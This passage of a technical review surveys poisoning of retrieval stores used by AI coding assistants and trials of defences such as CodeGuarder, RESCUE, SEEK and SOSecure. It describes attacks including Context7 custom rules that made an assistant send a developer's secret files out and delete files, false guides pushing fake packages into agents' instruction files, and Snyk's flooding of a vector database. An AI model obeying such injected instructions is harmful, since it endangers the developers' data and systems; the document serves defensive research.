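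Shmueli's runs show that the agent changes the instruction file, but they don't test whether the change affects later sessions, because each run began with a fresh copy of the project. He still describes the spread through the file as proven, on the grounds that future developers and agents will read it. A later agent seems likely to follow the altered file, but how often is unknown, especially for Opus, which had refused to put the package into the code.

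Nobody has tested whether a false guide would get through the project's review. Shmueli found documentation changes accepted within hours, some by the team members who had written them, while three proposed security fixes went unreviewed. SC Media's *New Context Hub service potentially exploitable in AI supply chain attacks* quotes him as saying he found no sign of automatic scanning for suspicious packages, though he couldn't be sure what happens internally. Quick acceptance doesn't necessarily mean the reviews were careless, but this record would encourage an attacker.

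### Context7

Context7, a similar service run by Upstash, had a flaw that attackers could exploit without a reviewer's approval. The service supplies up-to-date library documentation to assistants such as Cursor and Claude Code, and people have downloaded its software more than eight million times. Library owners could add "Custom Rules", instructions to help an assistant interpret the documentation.

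According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks*, Context7 passed a library owner's instructions to agents unchanged. An attacker could register a new library with a GitHub account, write harmful instructions and wait for an assistant to look it up. Researchers at the security firm Noma demonstrated this with instructions that made an assistant send a developer's secret files to an outside address and then delete files from the machine.

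The attack works only if someone asks about the attacker's library. Noma's researchers pointed out that an attacker can inflate the popularity rankings and trust scores that make a library look credible. They didn't measure how many developers such a library would attract, so their demonstration shows what one request can do but not how often such requests would occur.

Noma disclosed the flaw on 18 February 2026. Upstash began work the next day and released a fix on 23 February that filters the instructions. There is no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw before then.

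The official record, NVD's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* (2026), appeared much later, on 18 August. This entry in the US government's vulnerability database covers Context7 versions up to 2.1.2. The severity score is 6.4 out of 10, or medium, although the magazine had called the flaw critical. The detailed rating shows no harm to Context7 itself but high potential harm to the systems connected to it, which fits a poisoned store. VulnCheck's *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions* classifies the flaw as CWE-1427, a weakness type for software that fails to neutralise text before putting it in a language model's prompt. The existence of this category suggests that security specialists no longer see the problem as specific to one product.

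### Databases that anyone can change

The attacks so far use channels open to the public. An attacker who can write directly to the vector database has far more control. The database stores each text beside its embedding without checking that the two match, so the attacker can pair any text with any embedding and make an entry rank first for unrelated requests.

*RAGPoison* (2025), by the security company Snyk, shows this with Qdrant, a popular vector database whose standard installation doesn't require a password. Snyk loaded *Alice in Wonderland* in 179 pieces, then surrounded every piece with false entries, adding 274,944 in about 80 seconds. When a user asked for the cat's name, the system retrieved the false text instead of the book, and Google's Gemini 2.0 followed the instruction in it to reply "hacked".

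The false entries made up more than 99.9% of the store, far above the small poisoning ratios in the earlier experiments. Any inspection of the database would reveal them. The attacker would also have to return whenever somebody added new documents, to surround those with false entries. Snyk used Gemini 2.0 because the protections in the newer Gemini 2.5 blocked the instruction.

That last result concerns a blatant command to ignore everything else. Insecure code contains no such command, so the same protections might not work against it. Snyk didn't test code generation, and nobody seems to have combined this kind of access with insecure examples.

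As a remedy, Snyk recommends requiring a password and, where outsiders must be able to add documents, having the system compute the embeddings itself. The attacker then has to write text that actually resembles the expected request, as in the purpose-built attacks described earlier.

### Entries that agents write

Agents increasingly write material that other agents will read. Context Hub, for example, lets agents add notes to its documents for others. Shmueli mentions this feature but did not test it. His audit does show how one bad document can produce another. Across all three models, the agent copied the fake package into the instruction file in 132 of 240 runs.

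The new entry is harder to recognise than the original false guide. A reviewer who looks at the instruction file sees a payment security rule that the team's own tool wrote, with no sign that it came from a stranger's guide. Deleting the guide from the store wouldn't remove the rule from the file.

Stored entries can do harm even when no attacker wrote them. Agents in the SkillsBench experiments solved fewer tasks with instructions they had written themselves than with none. A wrong note affects one task if it stays in one agent's session, but it can affect everyone who retrieves it from a shared store. There seem to be no published measurements of how often this happens in stores that agents maintain.

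### Which routes people have used

These cases involve four ways for a bad entry to reach a prompt, and they differ in how much has happened outside a test.

| Route | What tests have shown | What has happened in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Public contribution to a shared store | Agents follow false guides and unfiltered instructions | No known attack on Context7; no malicious guide reported in Context Hub |
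| Material collected from public sites | Agents install unowned packages named in company documentation | Insecure and outdated code is common; Claude's package reached 15 outside systems |
| Direct writing to the database | False entries replace the real ones in the results | No reported case |
| Entries written by agents | Agents copy a fake package into lasting instructions | Chatbot traces in at least 1.4% of llms.txt files |

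Only the second route has clear evidence of bad material in wide circulation, and almost all of that material got there by accident. Fischer and colleagues looked for people who deliberately posted misleading Java answers and found none. The packages installed on company networks came from researchers who had deliberately made them harmless.

The lack of known attacks is only mildly reassuring. An unowned package leaves a record when it contacts a server, which is how the start-up could count its installations. An insecure example is harder to detect because the resulting program has an ordinary flaw, of a kind that models and people also produce without such an example. The developer would need a record of the prompt to trace the flaw to a particular entry.

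## Trials of defences

A defence can stop a bad entry when it enters the store, when the retriever ranks it, when the generator reads it, or after the code is finished. Most published trials test adding security advice to the retrieved examples in the prompt. Several defences that need fewer resources are still only proposals.

| Stage | Defence | Evidence so far | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
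| Store | Automatic screening of entries | Tested, with weak results | Small numbers of poisoned entries |
| Store | Checking where entries came from | Proposed | Flawed code from genuine projects |
| Store or output | Checking package names | Proposed | Flaws in the code itself |
| Search | Random choice among close matches | Proposed | Several poisoned entries for one task |
| Search | Keeping requests private | Tested indirectly | Tasks that anyone can guess |
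| Prompt | Adding security advice | Tested with clean and poisoned stores | The bad example stays in the prompt |
| Output | Scanning and repairing the code | Tested without poison | Malicious packages |

### Screening entries

The simplest way to screen examples is to search for calls known to be dangerous. Lin and colleagues tried this on CodeSearchNet, a public collection of functions that researchers often use as an example store. Of the 841 Java examples that called random-number functions, 684 (81%) relied on weak randomness. But searching for function names can't distinguish harmless uses of weak randomness, such as shuffling songs, from dangerous ones, such as creating password-reset links.

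A language model can read each entry in context, but clean entries vastly outnumber poisoned ones, so most of the entries it flags may be clean. The LLM judge from the February 2025 experiment flagged 72% of vulnerable C functions and about 12% of fixed ones. At those rates, it would flag 61 of the 85 poisoned entries in the CodePoisonRAG store and about 1,450 of the 12,053 clean ones, so only 4% of the flagged entries would be poisoned. An operator might accept losing about 12% of the clean entries, but 24 poisoned ones would remain, each aimed at a different task. Real screening would probably do worse, because that judge had a description of the flaw it was looking for.

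Other detectors look for statistical oddities, and Li and colleagues tested some of them on the functions they had planted for their altered embedding model. One method, activation clustering, groups entries by how the retriever represents them and looks for a suspicious group. Ten planted functions were enough for the attack to work but too few to form a visible pattern, so every attack in the comparison, including the older ones, went undetected at that number.

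Ye and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 to look for harmful code or suspicious packages in the retrieved documents, the complete prompt and the generated answer. It caught some attacks at each stage, but they judged its success rate low and the cost of reading every document high. They also considered banning comments that recommend a package, or filtering out strings of gibberish. Both rules would also affect legitimate documentation, which routinely recommends packages and often contains strange-looking strings.

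### Checking where an entry came from

A record of each entry's origin could catch some poison that looks harmless. CodePoisonRAG's entries are altered copies of public functions, so a program could compare each entry with the commit it came from and reject any that differed. No model would need to recognise the missing safety check.

The case for checking where retrieved code comes from rests on how the attack works, and the CodePoisonRAG experiments didn't test such a check. An attacker could get around it by publishing a new project, and it wouldn't stop vulnerable code from genuine projects. Human review of contributions could catch some of these cases, but the speed with which Context Hub accepted documents suggests that review can be cursory.

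For packages, an operator can set a stricter rule and allow only those on an approved list. Ye and colleagues discuss such a list but do not test it, and they worry that it would entrench packages that are already popular. A milder check would confirm that a package exists. This would have stopped agents from relying on the unowned package names in companies' documentation, but only until somebody registered them.

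### Choosing among close matches

The paper on the February experiment suggests taking the second-closest entry, or a random one from several close matches, instead of always taking the closest. It leaves the idea for later work, but its figures allow a rough estimate of the effect.

Using the second-closest entry instead of the closest would probably change little. The embedding model couldn't distinguish a function from its vulnerable version, so the second entry is about as likely to be the vulnerable one as the first.

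Choosing at random from the top five entries would reduce how often poisoned code reaches the prompt. In a clean store, the right function was among the top five for 91% of requests, and its vulnerable version should appear there about as often. Each would then reach the prompt about 18% of the time, whereas the poisoned function reached it in 38% of cases when the system took the closest entry. However, even in a store with no poison, the share of prompts containing the right function would fall from 79% to 18%. An attacker could also add more poisoned entries for the same task until they made up much of the top five.

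Keeping requests private would force an attacker to add far more entries, as the blind poisoning in the same experiment showed. However, CodePoisonRAG's attacker only had to guess the task, not the wording. Privacy should therefore help with unusual internal work, but less with common requests that anyone can guess, such as code to download a file or look up a customer.

### How CodeGuarder adds advice

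CodeGuarder, which Lin and colleagues introduced in April 2025, leaves the example store unchanged and adds a second store of security knowledge. To build the second store, they gave DeepSeek-V3 the description and type of each published flaw, along with the function before and after the patch. The model described what the function does, why it was unsafe and how the patch fixed it, and added short code examples of the mistake and the repair. They obtained about 15,000 pieces of advice from ReposVul, a vulnerability dataset.

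When a request arrives, a language model divides it into sub-tasks, such as allocating memory and copying a string. The retriever compares each sub-task with the stored descriptions of what code does and takes the two closest pieces of advice. If there are more than five sub-tasks, only the five with the highest risk scores keep their advice. The score of sub-task *i* is

$$W_i = \sum_{s \in S_i} w_s$$

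where *S*ᵢ is its retrieved advice and *w*ₛ is a weight for the type of flaw that each piece covers. The weights come from an earlier count of flaws in code by 13 language models. Advice about null pointers, which are memory addresses that point to nothing, gets 0.40. Advice about buffer overflows gets 0.26, and any type missing from the list gets 0.01.

SQL injection is missing from the list. Two warnings about it give a sub-task a score of 0.02, while two warnings about null pointers give 0.80. In a long request, the filter would therefore discard the SQL advice early, even if the database query were the most dangerous part. The filter seems to help on balance, since removing it lowered DeepSeek-V3's share of secure programs from 76.4% to 74.1%. Removing the division into sub-tasks lowered the share to 68.6%.

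### Results with clean and poisoned stores

These are the average percentages of vulnerable programs for four generators and four languages, using the tests described earlier:

| Store | Without CodeGuarder | With CodeGuarder |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 39.2 | 26.9 |
| Five foreseen poisoned entries per request | 49.4 | 33.5 |
| Blind poisoning, 10% | 40.0 | 26.8 |

Lin and colleagues report improvements of 20%, 32% and 22%, which are relative increases in the share of secure programs. In percentage points, the gains are 12, 16 and 13.

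Most of that gain came from preventing flaws that the generators would have written even without the poison. The foreseen entries raised the vulnerability rate by 10.3 points without CodeGuarder and by 6.6 points with it, so the advice removed only about a third of the poison's effect.

The benefit varied by type of flaw. With DeepSeek-V3, CodeGuarder prevented 89% of the general memory-buffer errors (CWE-119), 36% of the SQL injections and 8% of the path traversals, in which a user reaches files outside the intended folder. Lin and colleagues report that it secured 29% to 33% of the insecure programs, depending on the language. Those shares equal the net reductions in insecure programs, so they don't show how many safe programs became unsafe.

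The advice did not make ordinary code less likely to work. GPT-4o's pass@1 on HumanEval went from 89.0% to 89.6%, and the other generators also gained slightly. The security detector is a more serious concern. Advice that names a dangerous function can lead a generator to remove the pattern the detector searches for without making the program safe. In the paper's example, the repair replaces the C function `strcpy` with `strncpy`, which can still leave a string without a null terminator.

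### CodeGuarder against purpose-built poison

Gadey and colleagues later tested CodeGuarder against CodePoisonRAG's 85 altered functions, with an attacker who knew nothing about the defence. The similarity columns give the CodeBLEU score between the model's output and the poisoned entry.

| Generator | Successes, no defence | Successes, CodeGuarder | Similarity, no defence | Similarity, CodeGuarder |
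|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68 (80%) | 34 (40%) | 0.594 | 0.498 |
| CodeLlama | 79 (93%) | 60 (71%) | 0.623 | 0.499 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 68 (80%) | 51 (60%) | 0.589 | 0.517 |

With CodeLlama as the generator, 84 of the 85 poisoned entries still reached the prompt. The structure of CodeGuarder's prompt makes this unsurprising:

$$P = Q + E + \sum_i (q_i + S_i)$$

CodeGuarder adds advice *S*ᵢ for each sub-task *q*ᵢ to the request *Q* and the retrieved code *E*, but removes nothing from *E*. The generator therefore receives a finished function for the exact task requested, along with general warnings about parts of that task. It can appear to satisfy both by copying the function and adding a superficial check. Gadey and colleagues suspect that this often happened, which is consistent with similarity scores showing that the defended programs still resembled the poisoned code quite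 closely.

CodeGuarder's advice may also fail to cover the planted flaw, because the tool retrieves knowledge about code with a similar purpose, and two functions that both read files can have different weaknesses.

The poison accounts for 54 of CodeLlama's 79 successes without CodeGuarder, after subtracting the clean-store baseline of 25. CodeGuarder would presumably have reduced those 25 too. If it cut them by a quarter, as it did for CodeLlama in the clean-store test, 19 would remain, and the poison would account for 41 of the 60 successes with CodeGuarder. On this estimate, the advice removed only about a quarter of the poison's effect.

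Qwen benefited most from the defence. Gadey and colleagues attribute this to its being a general model rather than one specialised in code, but it is also much newer than the other two models and may follow instructions better. With the defence, the second judge counted 52 flawed programs from Qwen, while the first counted 34. The second judge had also counted more without the defence, so the reduction was nearly the same by either count (33 and 34 programs).

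These results probably show CodeGuarder under favourable conditions, since attackers who knew about it could prepare for it. Lin and colleagues also poisoned the code examples but left the security knowledge clean. Both come from public records of vulnerabilities, and any false advice in the security knowledge would reach the generator labelled as security guidance.

### Retrieval built for security

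Other systems use retrieval to prevent flaws that models introduce even without an attacker. Shi and Zhang (2025), in *RESCUE*, started from 704 vulnerable functions and their fixes, 372 in Python and 332 in C or C++. They grouped the functions by type of weakness, and GPT-4o summarised each group into a guideline and a list of usual causes. A program then cut each example from about 90 lines to 17, keeping only the lines connected with the fix.

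RESCUE first has the generator write a draft and explain what could go wrong with the task. It uses the explanation and the functions called in the draft to pick likely types of weakness, then searches for examples within those types. If nothing scores above a threshold, RESCUE adds no advice.

Just showing the model secure code is much less effective. When Shi and Zhang replaced the prepared store with the raw functions, two of three generators did worse than with no retrieval. They measured SecurePass@1, the share of programs that both pass ordinary tests and trigger no security warning, on CodeGuard+, a benchmark of 94 tasks. Llama-3.1-8B scored 56.2% with the full system, 53.7% without retrieval and 45.3% with the raw functions.

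*SEEK* (Gadey, Tohn and colleagues, 2026), a newer system from a group that includes two of CodePoisonRAG's developers, uses the same benchmark. It arranges 964 real fixes along the CWE list's tree of weakness types. A model predicts which weaknesses a request could lead to, the system searches those branches of the tree, and the model then checks the results and discards irrelevant ones. If a type has no stored fix, the search can use fixes for more specific types below it.

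| System and generator | SecurePass@1, alone | SecurePass@1, with system | Passing ordinary tests, alone | Passing ordinary tests, with system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RESCUE, GPT-4o mini | 58.2 | 63.0 | 80.7 | 77.3 |
| RESCUE, DeepSeek-V3 | 64.6 | 69.7 | 87.4 | 83.5 |
| RESCUE, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 59.3 | 65.1 | 88.3 | 80.6 |
| SEEK, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 61.3 | 69.6 | 85.1 | 81.7 |
| SEEK, Qwen3.6-35B | 63.2 | 68.5 | 88.1 | 87.9 |
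| SEEK, Gemma 4 31B | 64.7 | 77.4 | 93.6 | 89.6 |

Both systems make more programs secure but break some that used to work. On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 general programming tasks, RESCUE lowered GPT-4o mini's pass@1 from 54.6% to 45.2%. The average drop across six generators was 3.6 points.

On CWEval, where hand-written tests run the code with hostile inputs, RESCUE raised DeepSeek-V3's score from 52.8% to 65.4%, so its security gain isn't just an artefact of checking code with pattern-matching tools. A simpler system that retrieves the most similar secure example reached 61.9%, so RESCUE's elaborate preparation added less here than on CodeGuard+.

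SEEK's tree also accounts for only part of the full system's gain. Gemma 4 scored 73.4% with an ordinary search of the same fixes, nine points higher than it scored alone. The tree and the final check together added another four points, or about four of the 94 tasks.

SEEK's reported results on CyberSecEval narrowly beat CodeGuarder's, with 79.45% of programs free of warnings against 79.40%. However, SEEK's figure pools all 837 tasks, while CodeGuarder's averages the rates for three languages equally. Pooling both gives CodeGuarder 672 clean programs and SEEK 665. CodeGuarder also used Mistral-7B, a far smaller model than any of SEEK's generators.

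### Stack Overflow as a source of warnings

*SOSecure* (2025) describes a system that retrieves security discussions after the model has written its code. The system compares the code with Stack Overflow answers whose text or comments mention security, gives the model the closest discussions, and prompts it to consider whether the code should change. The model can then use warnings that a store of code alone would leave out.

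Mukherjee and Hellendoorn (2026), in *Inference-Time Safety For Code LLMs Via Retrieval-Augmented Revision*, tested retrieval-augmented revision with GPT-4 on programs that security scanners had flagged. The system used BM25 to retrieve five answers with their comments. On 240 Python programs from real chatbot conversations, it removed 96.7% of the flagged flaws, compared with 41.2% when GPT-4 revised the code without the discussions and 45.8% when it was told the type of weakness. No scanner found a new flaw in the revised code.

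The other samples are much smaller. On one set of C programs, the fix rate rose from 53.3% with an ordinary prompt to 73.3%. Together with the share of programs left unchanged, these percentages correspond to 8 and 11 repairs among 15 flagged programs, a difference of three. The discussions also tend to name the exact setting or function that the scanner checks for, which makes the flag easy to clear. Mukherjee and Hellendoorn checked by hand whether the revised programs still worked, but only for ten programs per dataset.

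In the CyberSecEval comparison that SEEK's developers published, SOSecure came last of seven methods, with 66% of programs free of warnings. The test counts all programs, not just those already flagged, so this result doesn't contradict the high fix rates, but it suggests that those rates won't carry over to everyday use.

All of these systems depend on the entries in their stores being trustworthy. SOSecure requires only a single upvote on the answer or a comment, and votes are a weak indicator of security. Even without deliberate poisoning, old discussions led it to keep outdated versions of TLS. RESCUE's store has 704 pairs, few enough for a person to read. None of the three systems was tested with a poisoned store in these experiments.

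### Checking the finished code

Checking the generated code can catch flaws regardless of their source. Shi and Zhang included two systems that do this in their comparison. Codexity runs a scanner on the code and asks the model to repair what it finds, up to three times. Averaged over six generators, this raised the share of secure programs by 6.1 points but lowered the share that worked by 7.4. The share that was both secure and working fell by 1.7 points. In INDICT, two model-based critics use tools and exchange critiques of the code. It raised the share of secure programs by 15.9 points, but that measure includes programs that don't work, and the share that worked fell by 43.5 points.

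Scanners that look for coding mistakes also miss the package attack. Ye and colleagues ran Bandit, a security scanner for Python, on code that DeepSeek-V3 wrote from clean and poisoned documentation. For matplotlib, it found an average of 0.13 problems per program with the clean pages and 0.10 with the poisoned ones. The differences for NumPy and pandas were just as small. The test was weak because only 3% to 27% of the programs imported the attacker's package, but Bandit checks how code is written and would not be expected to flag an unfamiliar package name.

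Running the code with an ordinary test will reveal an outdated call, but the unsafe customer function will pass. A test with a hostile input would catch the unsafe function, but somebody has to think of that input and write the test. A separate review by a current model looks more promising than GPT-4's attempts at revision, because the coding agents described earlier recognised the flaw in about 70% of their own vulnerable programs when asked. That figure covers only programs already known to be flawed, so it doesn't show how often such a reviewer would raise a false alarm.

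### What the defences cost

In the CodePoisonRAG test, CodeGuarder raised the average number of tokens per request from 1,238 to 2,236 and the time from 5.2 to 9.2 seconds. The answers also became about three times as long, increasing from 472 to 1,437 characters.

RESCUE is slower because it writes a draft first. Its steps took 11.4 seconds with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, compared with 2.8 for the draft alone, and 30.7 seconds with DeepSeek-V3, compared with 12.8. On a sample task, SEEK took 22 seconds with one generator and 32 with another. Most of that time went to the extra model calls, and the search took less than a quarter of a second.

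Such delays would be too long for a tool that completes lines as a developer types. They matter far less for an agent that already works on a task for minutes, though it could spend the time running tests instead. The operator could compare each entry with its original source once, when the entry is added to the store, so this check would not slow down requests.
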